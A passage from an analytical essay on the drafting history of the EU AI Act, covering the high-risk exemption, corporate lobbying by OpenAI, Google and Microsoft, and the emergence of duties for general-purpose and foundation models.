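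Parliament's version exempted providers that had safeguards. The final law makes the absence of safeguards part of the definition of the banned product, which suggests that the authorities would have to prove that absence. The final wording is stricter in other respects, since it adds audio and a detailed standard of consent.

Under the recitals, the ban on intimate images also excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A scandal over Grok's images prompted the ban. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, thousands of women and teenagers had complained that Grok "undressed" them and put them in bikinis. Many of these images may therefore be outside the ban, although other laws may still apply to them.

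The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. That day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, which companies and campaigners can comment on until 8 January 2027.

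## The high-risk list and the exemption from it

Few commercial products come close to being banned, but many more come close to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Under the 2021 proposal, a system intended for any listed use was high-risk, however small its role. Under the final Act, a provider can treat such a system as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. Companies had asked for an exemption like this, but governments were probably working on one before the best-documented request arrived.

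The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name the eight areas on the list: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only specific uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it includes software that allocates shifts according to workers' past performance, but not software that allocates desks in a shared office. The Commission must review the list every year and can add or remove uses under certain conditions.

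Suppose a software firm sells recruiters two tools. The ranking tool compares each CV with the job description, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top 20. The formatting tool copies names, qualifications and previous jobs from CVs into a uniform template in a searchable database. With either tool, a recruiter decides whom to interview.

### From an automatic rule to a conditional one

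The employment entry in the 2021 proposal covered systems for recruitment or selection, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications, evaluating candidates". The ranking tool plainly fell under it. The formatting tool probably did too, because the firm sells it for recruitment and the proposal made no exception for minor tasks.

The first condition seems to have entered the text with the Czech presidency's draft of 15 July 2022. Under that draft, a listed system was high-risk if its output took effect without a human validating it, or if the output was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision and could therefore lead to a significant risk. The Council position of December 2022 instead made every listed system high-risk unless its output was purely accessory and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission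 was to specify later what "purely accessory" meant.

The seller of the ranking tool could have tried to use this test, since recruiters make the decision and the score is only one factor. But a recruiter who receives 400 applications and reads only the top 20 has let the tool reject the other 380. The seller of the formatting tool had a much stronger case that its tool was accessory.

Under Parliament's position of June 2023, the test was the level of risk rather than the role of the system's output. A listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm, judged by factors such as the severity, probability and duration of the harm and the number of people it could affect. A provider that thought its system fell below this level had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, which had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and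 sold it before the three months ended could face a fine.

During the trilogue, the Commission suggested a compromise that people in Brussels called the "filter". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it set three conditions under which a system would count as posing no significant risk, and providers would assess for themselves whether their system met one. The negotiators agreed to the filter in principle in late October 2023.

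The final Article 6(3) has four conditions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and one of these applies:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking with the bar association that an applicant is a registered lawyer.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the language of a finished document.
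- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. An audit of old, anonymised hiring decisions for bias is an example.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents that an official will then read.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things about them such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The ranking tool scores people on their suitability for a job, so it cannot be exempt. The formatting tool only reorganises what applicants wrote, so it does not profile them.

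| Version | When a listed system is high-risk | Ranking tool | Formatting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Always | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
| Czech draft, July 2022 | If no human validates the output, or if the output is more than accessory to a human decision | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Council position, December 2022 | Unless the output is purely accessory | High-risk, but open to argument | Probably not high-risk |
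| Parliament position, June 2023 | If it poses a significant risk of harm | Very probably high-risk | Not high-risk if the authority does not object |
| Final Act, 2024 | Unless it meets one of four conditions, and always if it profiles people | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |

The repeated redrafting therefore affected these two products less than one might expect. The ranking tool was high-risk in all five versions, although its seller had more room to argue otherwise under the Council's and Parliament's texts than under the final one. The formatting tool left the category in 2022 and stayed out. The procedure changed most between 2022 and 2024, including who has to be told about an exemption.

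### The requests for a case-by-case test

Several companies complained to the Commission that the categories were too broad. In the letters that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Uber called it "problematic" that all AI systems used in employment were high-risk "instead of a case-by-case assessment". Snap objected to the listing of biometric categorisation, and Spotify said it was concerned about the high-risk categories but did not name any. The US government asked for something similar in its October 2022 non-paper.

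These requests have a reasonable argument behind them. Under the 2021 wording, a program that schedules job interviews could have needed the same risk management, documentation and human oversight as one that rejects applicants. Applying those duties to the scheduler would cost its maker money, do little for applicants, and take up time that authorities could spend checking the program that rejects people.

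Uber got a case-by-case exemption, though it probably doesn't cover the systems that matter most to its drivers. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that a ride-hailing platform uses to adjust drivers' pay according to passenger ratings, acceptance rates and completion times. A food delivery app that tells couriers where demand will be high is outside the list, as long as couriers can ignore the advice without penalty. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no date for Uber's complaint, so it is hard to say whether Uber complained before the Czech draft.

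Microsoft welcomed Parliament's opt-out but disliked the duty to notify the authorities, which it said lacked the resources to deal with notifications. It suggested that companies carry out the assessment internally and hand it over only if an authority asks. Microsoft must have made this request while the trilogue was still running, because it responds to Parliament's text and appears in a report published in November 2023.

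The final Act comes close to what Microsoft wanted. Under Article 6(4), the provider documents its assessment before selling the system and gives it to the authority on request, and authorities do not get three months to object. But the provider also has to register the system in an EU database, which Microsoft had not proposed. Microsoft's request may have helped to end the notification duty, but several others probably wanted the same outcome. The Commission was suggesting self-assessment during the same negotiations, and governments had their own reasons not to want thousands of notifications sent to understaffed agencies.

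The Council adopted its own exemption six months before Parliament did, although Corporate Europe Observatory blames Parliament for introducing this "major loophole". Both positions changed the 2021 rule, so the trilogue negotiations were about what form the exemption should take, not whether to have one.

### OpenAI's request on job descriptions and exam questions

The most specific documented request came from OpenAI in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had sent a seven-page White Paper to Commission and Council officials. Time obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in full. Much of it is about general-purpose AI, but the last part is about education and employment.

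OpenAI accepted that a system should be high-risk if it makes employment decisions or if employers rely on it as a "primary input". But it worried that the phrase "advertising vacancies", read strictly, might cover one of its customers, which used GPT-3, an earlier language model, to help people write and edit job descriptions. Similarly, "assessing students" could have included drafting exam questions, even if a teacher then chose and edited them. OpenAI argued that in both cases a person reviewed the text and the risk to anyone's rights was low.

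The company already drew a similar line for its own customers. It would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to suggest text for a job advert that someone would check before publication.

OpenAI also proposed replacement wording that went further than its examples. The employment entry would have covered systems intended "to make decisions" about people's suitability for a job. OpenAI kept screening, filtering and evaluating candidates as examples of such decisions, so the ranking tool would probably have stayed on the high-risk list. But its seller would have had a new argument that the recruiter, not the tool, makes the decision.

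Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption added after the paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He said it exempted systems that have no material impact on human decisions or that merely aid them. Both the Council and Parliament had adopted exemptions by then, and his description fits the Council's accessory test better than Parliament's test of significant risk.

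Leufer is right about the result, but the dates make it doubtful that OpenAI caused it. If the July draft already contained the accessory test, a paper sent in September cannot have prompted it. OpenAI knew the July draft, because the White Paper welcomes another change in it, the power for the Commission to remove uses from the list. That power is also in the final Act, but it was not OpenAI's doing, because the Czech presidency had written it before OpenAI praised it.

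Three OpenAI employees had already met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the Commission's minutes, were worried that more systems would count as high-risk by default. The meeting took place a month before the Czech draft, early enough to have influenced it. But a Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", so the wording probably didn't come from that meeting. The White Paper could still have affected the drafts between September and December. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for the paper. If so, officials were more likely to read it, and some may already have been looking for ways to narrow the text.

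The changes to the list itself give a more mixed picture:

| Entry | 2021 proposal | OpenAI's suggestion | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | "Advertising vacancies" | "Determining access to job vacancies" | Placing "targeted job advertisements" |
| Recruitment in general | Systems used for recruitment or selection | Systems that make decisions about suitability | Systems used for recruitment or selection |
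| Tests and exams | "Assessing students" and people taking admission tests | "Evaluating performance", including in admission tests | Evaluating learning outcomes |
| Number of education uses | Two | Two | Four |

The final wording on adverts does not cover a program that only drafts job descriptions, and the wording on exams seems to cover marking but not writing questions. OpenAI therefore got the outcome it wanted on both of its examples. It did not get the restriction it wanted to systems that make decisions, and the education entry grew to include systems that assess what level of education a person should receive or watch for cheating. If OpenAI had steered the drafting, it would presumably have avoided those additions.

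A program that writes job descriptions may not need the exemption. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission places a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording outside the employment entry, because it does not recruit or select anyone. The same reasoning should cover a program that drafts the advert. But the Commission treats a system that chooses which social media users see the advert as high-risk, because people who never see a vacancy cannot apply for it.

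### The criticism of self-classification

Parliament's legal service examined the Commission's filter during the trilogue and strongly advised against it. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the lawyers as writing that the filter "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, which appeared to conflict with the general aim of the Act. More than a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement calling the exemption a "dangerous loophole" because a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. They wanted to go back to the 2021 rule.

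Negotiators adjusted the filter but kept it. The final text limits the provider's freedom, whether or not the lawyers' opinion was the reason. The profiling rule keeps many of the systems that campaigners worried about most out of the exemption. The provider has to write down its reasoning and register the system. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

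Part of the campaigners' complaint applies to the whole high-risk regime, because most providers of listed systems check their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only the biometric ones can require assessment by an outside body. The seller of the ranking tool assesses its own product, even though the tool is clearly high-risk. Providers would also have made the first judgment about whether a system was high-risk under the 2021 proposal, because they define the intended purpose that determines whether it is on the list.

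But under the final exemption, providers have to judge whether a tool materially influences decisions, which outsiders find harder to check. Anyone can read in a brochure that a tool is for recruitment, but to judge its influence, an authority has to find out how recruiters use it, for instance whether they ever interview people outside the top 20. The provider may not know this either, because it has to write its assessment before the tool goes on sale. The legal service's objection is strongest here, and Parliament's three-month review would only partly have met it, since the authority would have been judging the same untested product.

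### Recommender systems on social media

Parliament tried to lengthen the list that companies were trying to shorten. In June 2023 it added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, the software that chooses which other users' posts to show someone. It used the Digital Services Act's threshold for "very large", which is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final Act omits this entry but keeps a neighbouring addition, which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of elections or how people vote.

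Parliament's version would not have made every recommender high-risk automatically. A platform could have notified the authority that its system posed no significant risk, although this would have been hard to argue for one that reaches tens of millions of people. The trilogue removed recommenders from the high-risk list, but it also denied the exemption to listed systems that profile people. Had recommenders stayed on the list, platforms could not have used the exemption, because recommenders evaluate each user's interests and behaviour, which is profiling.

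Platforms such as Facebook had a strong interest in the removal of Parliament's entry on recommender systems. Meta's 134-page paper reached governments while the entry was still under discussion, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that it mentioned recommenders. Spotify's vague complaint about the categories is not good evidence of lobbying against the entry either, because the entry concerned users' posts on social media and would probably not have covered a music service.

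Overlap with the Digital Services Act is a simpler explanation. That law already requires very large platforms to undergo audits and to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. Governments could oppose a second set of duties for the same software without prompting from the companies. The high-risk rules would, however, have added specific requirements on data, logging and human oversight before a platform could put a new recommender into use.

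The 2026 amendment followed the same approach. It gave the Commission the power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, and made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining them. A recommender system can still be high-risk if it serves another purpose on the list, such as targeting job adverts.

### What the Omnibus changed about registration

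A provider that classifies a listed system as not high-risk must register it in the EU database, which is how anyone outside the company and the authorities can learn of the classification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but say it should be simpler. The regulation removes the requirement for providers to enter a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk and a list of the member states where the system is available.

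For the formatting tool, the entry would still name the firm and the product, describe the intended purpose and state which of the four conditions the firm relies on. A journalist or a rejected applicant could see that the firm claims the tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. The firm keeps its full reasoning on file, and only an authority can ask for it.

Leaving out the summary might save providers an hour, since they still have to write the full assessment. Outsiders lose more than providers gain, because the summary was the only part of the reasoning they could have read and challenged. Campaigners who wanted a check on self-classification kept the database, but without its most informative field.

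The Omnibus did not change the four conditions or the profiling rule. The postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027, and they apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until it does, a provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years if its maker does not change the design significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

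### How the draft guidelines read the exemption

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are overdue and still in draft, but companies are already classifying their products. The draft is the most detailed indication of how authorities will judge them.

The Commission generally takes a strict view, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises companies to interpret the four conditions narrowly. The European Commission's draft says that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement matters only if it helps to show that the system's own task is procedural, is preparatory, or improves finished human work. The seller of the ranking tool therefore cannot exempt it just by promising that a recruiter will make the final choice. OpenAI's point that a person reviews every job description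 would not be enough by itself either, though the task in that case is harmless for other reasons.

The Commission also wants to stop companies from dividing a high-risk system into exempt parts. If several components together influence a decision about a person, it treats them as one system. Freshfields, a law firm, says this includes AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, and that only "genuinely separable" components can be left out of the combined system. So if a company sells a CV-formatting tool and a CV-ranking tool as a package, and the formatting tool supplies the data for the ranking, the formatting tool loses its exemption.

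If a provider presents a chatbot or other system without a single purpose as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will consider those uses part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages people to use the system for it. The Commission's position is stricter than the regulator's argument about acceptable-use policies, because a provider could make its chatbot high-risk without ever mentioning recruitment. A provider can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all of its documentation and marketing.

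Whether a system is high-risk can depend as much on who uses it as on what it does. An employment agency's program that matches jobseekers with vacancies is high-risk, because its suggestions affect which people employers hear about. A program that jobseekers themselves use to rank vacancies is not on the high-risk list, even if it runs on the same software. Neither is one that helps them tailor a CV to a particular job. In both cases the employer neither controls the tool nor sees its recommendations.

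The European Commission gives an example that closely resembles the formatting tool, a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts this system as a narrow procedural task but cites point (d) of Article 6(3), which covers preparatory tasks. This looks like a drafting error, but providers must state in the EU database which condition they rely on, so the Commission should clarify in the final version which one applies.

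Sorting information can affect who gets a job. Suppose the formatting tool fails to recognise a nursing degree in 2% of CVs from applicants who trained in the country and in 10% of CVs from those who trained abroad. A recruiter who searches the database for qualified nurses will miss those applicants, even though no one has ranked or profiled them and the tool has only copied text into boxes. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission denies the exemption to linked components that "structure or feed outputs" with a material influence on individual cases. A rejected nurse could argue that the database does this, while the firm could point to the Commission's own example.

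## General-purpose AI from the first draft to Parliament's vote, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and did not mention general-purpose AI. A CV-ranking tool was easy to classify as high-risk because its maker sells it for recruitment, which is on the high-risk list. The language model inside the tool was harder to classify, since the company that trained it may also sell it to novelists and tax advisers. By June 2023, both the Council and Parliament wanted to impose duties on the companies that train such models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several trade associations had lobbied against treating general-purpose AI as high-risk, and they were more successful in delaying and lightening the duties than in preventing them.

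### A model without an intended purpose

Suppose a software firm with 12 employees builds the ranking tool on a language model that it rents from a large company. The firm sends the model a CV and a job description, and the model returns a score. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must ensure, among other things, that the training data are of adequate quality. But the firm did not train the model and cannot inspect the data. The large company can, but has no duty to, because it never offered the model for recruitment.

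According to Council minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission at first thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". This follows from the Act's logic that risk comes from how a system is used, so whoever chooses the use should be responsible for it. That logic works less well when that person has to vouch for a component that only its maker can examine.

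Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, wrote the Commission's view into the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered became its provider, as did anyone who built it, "with or without modifying it", into a product with such a purpose. This was because general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", according to the accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The 12-person firm would have had every high-risk duty even without changing the model, and the large company would have had none.

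This suited the companies that train models, but their best-documented requests all date from 2022, so it more likely came from governments. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency based its draft on written comments from 18 member states and on discussions in the Council.

Article 52a made general-purpose AI a subject of the negotiations. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer was pleased that regulating general AI was "on the table" for the first time, although Article 52a did not cover model makers.

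### The French draft of May 2022

Some campaigners wanted the opposite of the Slovenian rule. The Future of Life Institute, which had also asked for a wider ban on manipulation, lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. On 31 March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published an opinion by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) shows that she criticised Article 52a for targeting those who adapt or use a model.

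Six weeks later France, which had taken over the presidency, deleted the article. The campaigners had asked first, so they may have influenced the change, but timing alone is no better evidence of their influence than of companies' influence.

The French draft is in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May. It defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. This broad category covered simple translation programs as well as large language models, and it included open-source software.

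The drafters dealt with the missing purpose by substituting another test. Where the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, the maker of a general-purpose system had to read "possible use" as a high-risk system or as part of one. If customers could use the model to rank job applicants, its maker had to:

- manage the risks and control the quality of the data
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
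- provide instructions, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- monitor the system after putting it on the market
- give companies that built high-risk products on it the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets

France left out the requirements for automatic logs and human oversight. Makers could also check their own compliance, and the check did not have to cover a quality management system.

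Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from the duties. A larger company was exempt if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses, provided it did so in good faith and did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The large company in the example could therefore accept the duties or forbid recruitment uses. If it forbade them, the 12-person firm would have needed another model.

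Some governments welcomed the draft and others said that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", according to minutes of a meeting on 17 May, also obtained by Schyns. The Commission now supported including it. Edwards told the New Statesman that the French text was "a big improvement" on the Slovenian one but not perfect. Brookings (2022), an American think tank, published a post calling the Council's change unusual and harmful.

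### Who should answer for the model

In April 2022, before France presented its draft, Google vice-president Marian Croak said at a Politico conference that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. In a paper for the Commission dated 11 July, which Schyns obtained, Google repeated this position, arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the requirements on data, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

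Microsoft argued in a letter to the Czech presidency that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a general-purpose tool is for. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, wanted companies to be free to divide the responsibilities by contract. In a non-paper of October 2022, the US made much the same case as Google and Microsoft.

Their argument is convincing for duties that depend on how a tool is used. Nobody can test how well a tool ranks nurses, or decide when a recruiter should overrule it, without knowing that it ranks nurses. France had already taken some account of this in May by leaving out human oversight. The argument is weak for duties that depend on how the model was built, because only the company that trained it knows what data it used and which faults its own tests found.

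Google was also more flexible in private than in its public statements. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, cites a record of Google's meeting with the Commission on 28 June 2022. Google was willing to keep technical documentation and to inform the companies that build on its models. It objected to carrying most of the burden and asked for exemptions for open-source and research models. So by the summer of 2022, Google and the French presidency agreed that model makers should share some information, and disagreed mainly about who should assess the risks and the data.

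The main objection to the companies' approach was that it would move costs to small firms. For example, if a proper check of a model's training data cost €200,000 and 50 small firms built recruitment tools on the model, separate checks would cost them €10 million in total, assuming the large company let them see the data at all. The large company could do one check for €200,000 and share the results, although each firm would still have to test its own tool. The companies' best answer is that most customers use such models for low-risk tasks. If nobody builds a recruitment tool on the model, the check does little to protect job applicants.

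The small firm could in principle solve the problem with a contract that lets it see the test results before it buys access. But a firm with 12 employees has little bargaining power over one of the few companies that can train such a model.

The dispute over small firms came into the open with a letter organised by the software association BSA, which Microsoft founded in 1988. In the letter, dated 27 September 2022, BSA (2022) and other associations, ten in all, urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They gave four reasons: the proposals would

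- abandon the principle of regulating AI according to its risk
- burden low-risk AI with retroactive duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet
- harm open-source development in Europe
- hold back the use of AI and innovation

Large technology companies had asked members of the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, to support the letter. Sebastiano Toffaletti, the alliance's secretary general, told Schyns that the alliance had advised its members not to sign because it saw no benefit for small companies or start-ups. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, did sign.

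The alliance's refusal weakens BSA's claim to speak for small companies, but small companies had differing interests. BSA told Schyns that small developers would face "sometimes technically insurmountable requirements". France had already exempted small developers in May, so this was a poor objection to the French draft. BSA also argued that small users might lose access to AI tools. That point is harder to dismiss, because a large company could withdraw a model or raise its price to cover the cost of complying. According to Wang, the research centre AI Sweden also worried that duties on developers would hurt small firms.

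### The Czech presidency postpones the details

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and presented its proposal on 23 September. According to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), general-purpose AI stayed in the Act, but the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to it directly. The Commission would decide how to apply them in an implementing act, a set of more detailed rules that the main law empowers it to adopt. It would first assess the impact and consider "technical feasibility and market and technological developments". Wang puts the deadline for the implementing act at 18 months after the AI Act's entry into force. The Council adopted these provisions unchanged in December, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

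BSA published its letter four days after the Czech draft, so the letter cannot have caused the postponement, although its signatories may have made the same points privately beforehand. Microsoft's letter came later, on 7 November according to Wang, who describes it as a joint letter from 23 companies and research bodies. That makes it less clearly Microsoft's own request than Schyns suggests. Both letters could still have changed the Council's final position, but the wording stayed the same.

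Google's July paper is a more likely influence on the Czech draft, since Google sent it ten weeks earlier. Its complaint that the duties were impossible in practice also fits the draft's new reference to technical feasibility. But such wording is common, and Google had asked for exemption from the duties, not a delay. The disagreement among governments, which had been divided since May, explains the postponement at least as well. Leaving the details for later allowed both sides to accept the text. Wang also quotes the presidency's explanation that member states would be fully involved and have the final say on how the requirements applied.

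Schyns called the postponement a win for Big Tech, and it did give the companies time and another chance to lobby before the duties took effect. But they had wanted general-purpose AI left out, and the Council kept it in. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, still complained in November that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of the risk-based approach. In the same statement, it objected to leaving the criteria for high-risk systems to an implementing act, because investors would face uncertainty in the meantime.

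### OpenAI's request for an easier exemption

In its White Paper, OpenAI wanted an exemption it could be sure of qualifying for. Unlike BSA's letter, the paper did not ask the Council to delete the French rules on general-purpose AI.

Wang dates the paper to May 2023, probably because the released copy has a Commission register number from that month. Time's date of September 2022 is much more likely, because OpenAI comments on drafts from June and July 2022 and names GPT-3 as its language model, without mentioning ChatGPT. The paper probably also predates the Czech draft of 23 September, which OpenAI does not discuss in it.

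OpenAI had already raised general-purpose AI at its June 2022 meeting with the Commission, according to the minutes in Perrigo's article. In the White Paper it said it expected to qualify for the French exemption because it already restricted high-risk uses and monitored its customers. But it was worried about the condition on misuse, because a company that tests its model and finds that people can misuse it has "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and so loses the exemption, while a company that doesn't test might keep it. OpenAI warned that the rule could encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks".

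This was a good objection to the drafting. OpenAI's replacement would have exempted a provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures". Under this wording, a company that found a serious problem could stay exempt from all the duties on general-purpose systems if its response was reasonable, and the company would be the first to judge whether the response met that standard. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". He added that companies boasted about their safety measures but objected to proposals to make them a legal minimum.

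OpenAI also asked that safety updates not trigger a new conformity assessment unless the provider could reasonably expect them to harm people's health, safety or rights. It gave the example of a hate speech filter, which needs frequent updates as the language of hate speech changes. If an update later turned out to have a harmful effect, the provider would have to undo it and get a new assessment before using it again.

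OpenAI's remaining request on general-purpose AI concerned the April 2022 draft report by Parliament's committees. The report would have put systems on the high-risk list if they generated text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or convincing fake audio and video of real people. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, might become high-risk just because they were capable of producing such content. It thought the Act's separate duty to label AI-made content was enough.

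### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Members of Parliament had tabled thousands of amendments by June 2022. On general-purpose AI, Schyns found that the political groups held very different positions:

- The Greens and the Left wanted a system to be high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate".
- The centre-right European People's Party wanted a limited assessment covering risk management, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
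- The liberal Renew group wanted the original makers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The European Conservatives and Reformists wanted no automatic duties.

The conservatives evidently copied the Council. Their amendment, which companies would have liked, repeats the key phrase of Slovenia's Article 52a almost word for word. Renew also cited a Council proposal to justify its amendment, though it argued, as Google and others did, that each company in the supply chain should have the right responsibilities.

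Parliament's negotiators had still not settled the question at the end of the year. A margin note in their draft recorded that general-purpose AI would be "treated separately". When the two lead members proposed in March 2023 to make systems such as ChatGPT high-risk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

Lobbyists responded quickly. That month the American Chamber of Commerce declared seven meetings with MEPs, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declared four each. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak as saying that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", while Microsoft's staff argued for voluntary commitments. According to Wang, the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan argued that companies that use AI should bear most of the responsibility, and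 the French association Hub France IA wanted lighter rules for open-source and research models.

In April Parliament's negotiators turned to a narrower category, foundation models. They took the term from researchers at Stanford, who used it for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Under Article 28b of the text that Parliament adopted on 14 June, the provider of a foundation model had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to use suitable training data and write extensive documentation for companies that built on the model. Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, had to disclose that the content was AI-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

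For the 12-person firm, this was more useful than the Council's position. The large company would have had to examine its data and supply documentation whether or not it expected anyone to use the model for recruitment. According to Wang, a provider could no longer avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses, and open-source models were not exempt. The small firm would still have had to meet all the high-risk duties for its own tool.

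Corporate Europe Observatory sees the move to foundation models as a success for the companies, while Wang sees a Parliament that became stricter despite heavy lobbying. They are comparing the text with different starting points. The companies avoided the high-risk label in the March 2023 proposal, but they faced more definite duties than under the Council's position. These duties applied regardless of how anyone used the model, which the companies had argued against for a year. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights thought Parliament's text was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems.

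OpenAI's record was also mixed. Parliament's text did not include the high-risk entry for generated content, and Chander told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." But OpenAI had sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, and Parliament's lead members proposed a similar rule six months later. OpenAI's influence more plausibly came through its seven declared meetings with members in 2023, alongside opposition from members such as Voss. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models. OpenAI's proposal for an easier exemption failed because Parliament removed the exemption altogether.

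In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. The threat did not stop Parliament from adopting the duties three weeks later.

Perrigo reported in Time on 20 June that several of OpenAI's proposed amendments made it into the "final text" of the law, but that text was Parliament's negotiating position. The trilogue went on for almost six more months, so the article cannot show what OpenAI achieved in the Act itself.

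### How much ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. The Council was not reacting to the chatbot, because it had drafted its position before the release. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* mentions the two events together, which could suggest otherwise.

| Date | Draft, request or event | Duties for the company that trains the model |
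|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian draft | None, unless it offers the model for a purpose that the Act covers |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft | Most high-risk requirements, unless it is small or excludes high-risk uses in good faith |
| 11 July 2022 | Google's paper | No high-risk duties |
| September 2022 | OpenAI's White Paper | None of the French duties if it excludes high-risk uses, assesses misuse and takes reasonable precautions |
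| 23 September 2022 | Czech draft, kept in the Council position | Some high-risk requirements, after the Commission decides how they apply |
| 27 September 2022 | BSA's letter | None |
| 7 November 2022 | Letter from Microsoft and others | No separate rules |
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for foundation models, whatever their use |

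The biggest reversal, from the Slovenian presidency's exclusion of general-purpose AI to the French presidency's proposal to impose duties on its providers, came more than six months before ChatGPT's release. So did Parliament's first attempt to classify some text generators as high-risk, and the European People's Party's amendment, which contained several of the duties that Parliament later placed on foundation models.

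The arrival of ChatGPT explains Parliament's final text much better. The negotiators had put general-purpose AI aside in December 2022, but by March they were proposing rules aimed at systems like ChatGPT. At about the same time, Italy temporarily banned the chatbot over privacy concerns, which made the risks harder to treat as hypothetical. The duties on AI-made content and copyrighted training data also fit the public debate about chatbots and image generators. Parliament would probably have regulated general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT, since most of its groups had already proposed some duties for model makers. But it might well have tied those duties to possible high-risk uses, as France had done, leaving companies that forbade such uses with few obligations.

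## The compute threshold for systemic risk and the code of practice

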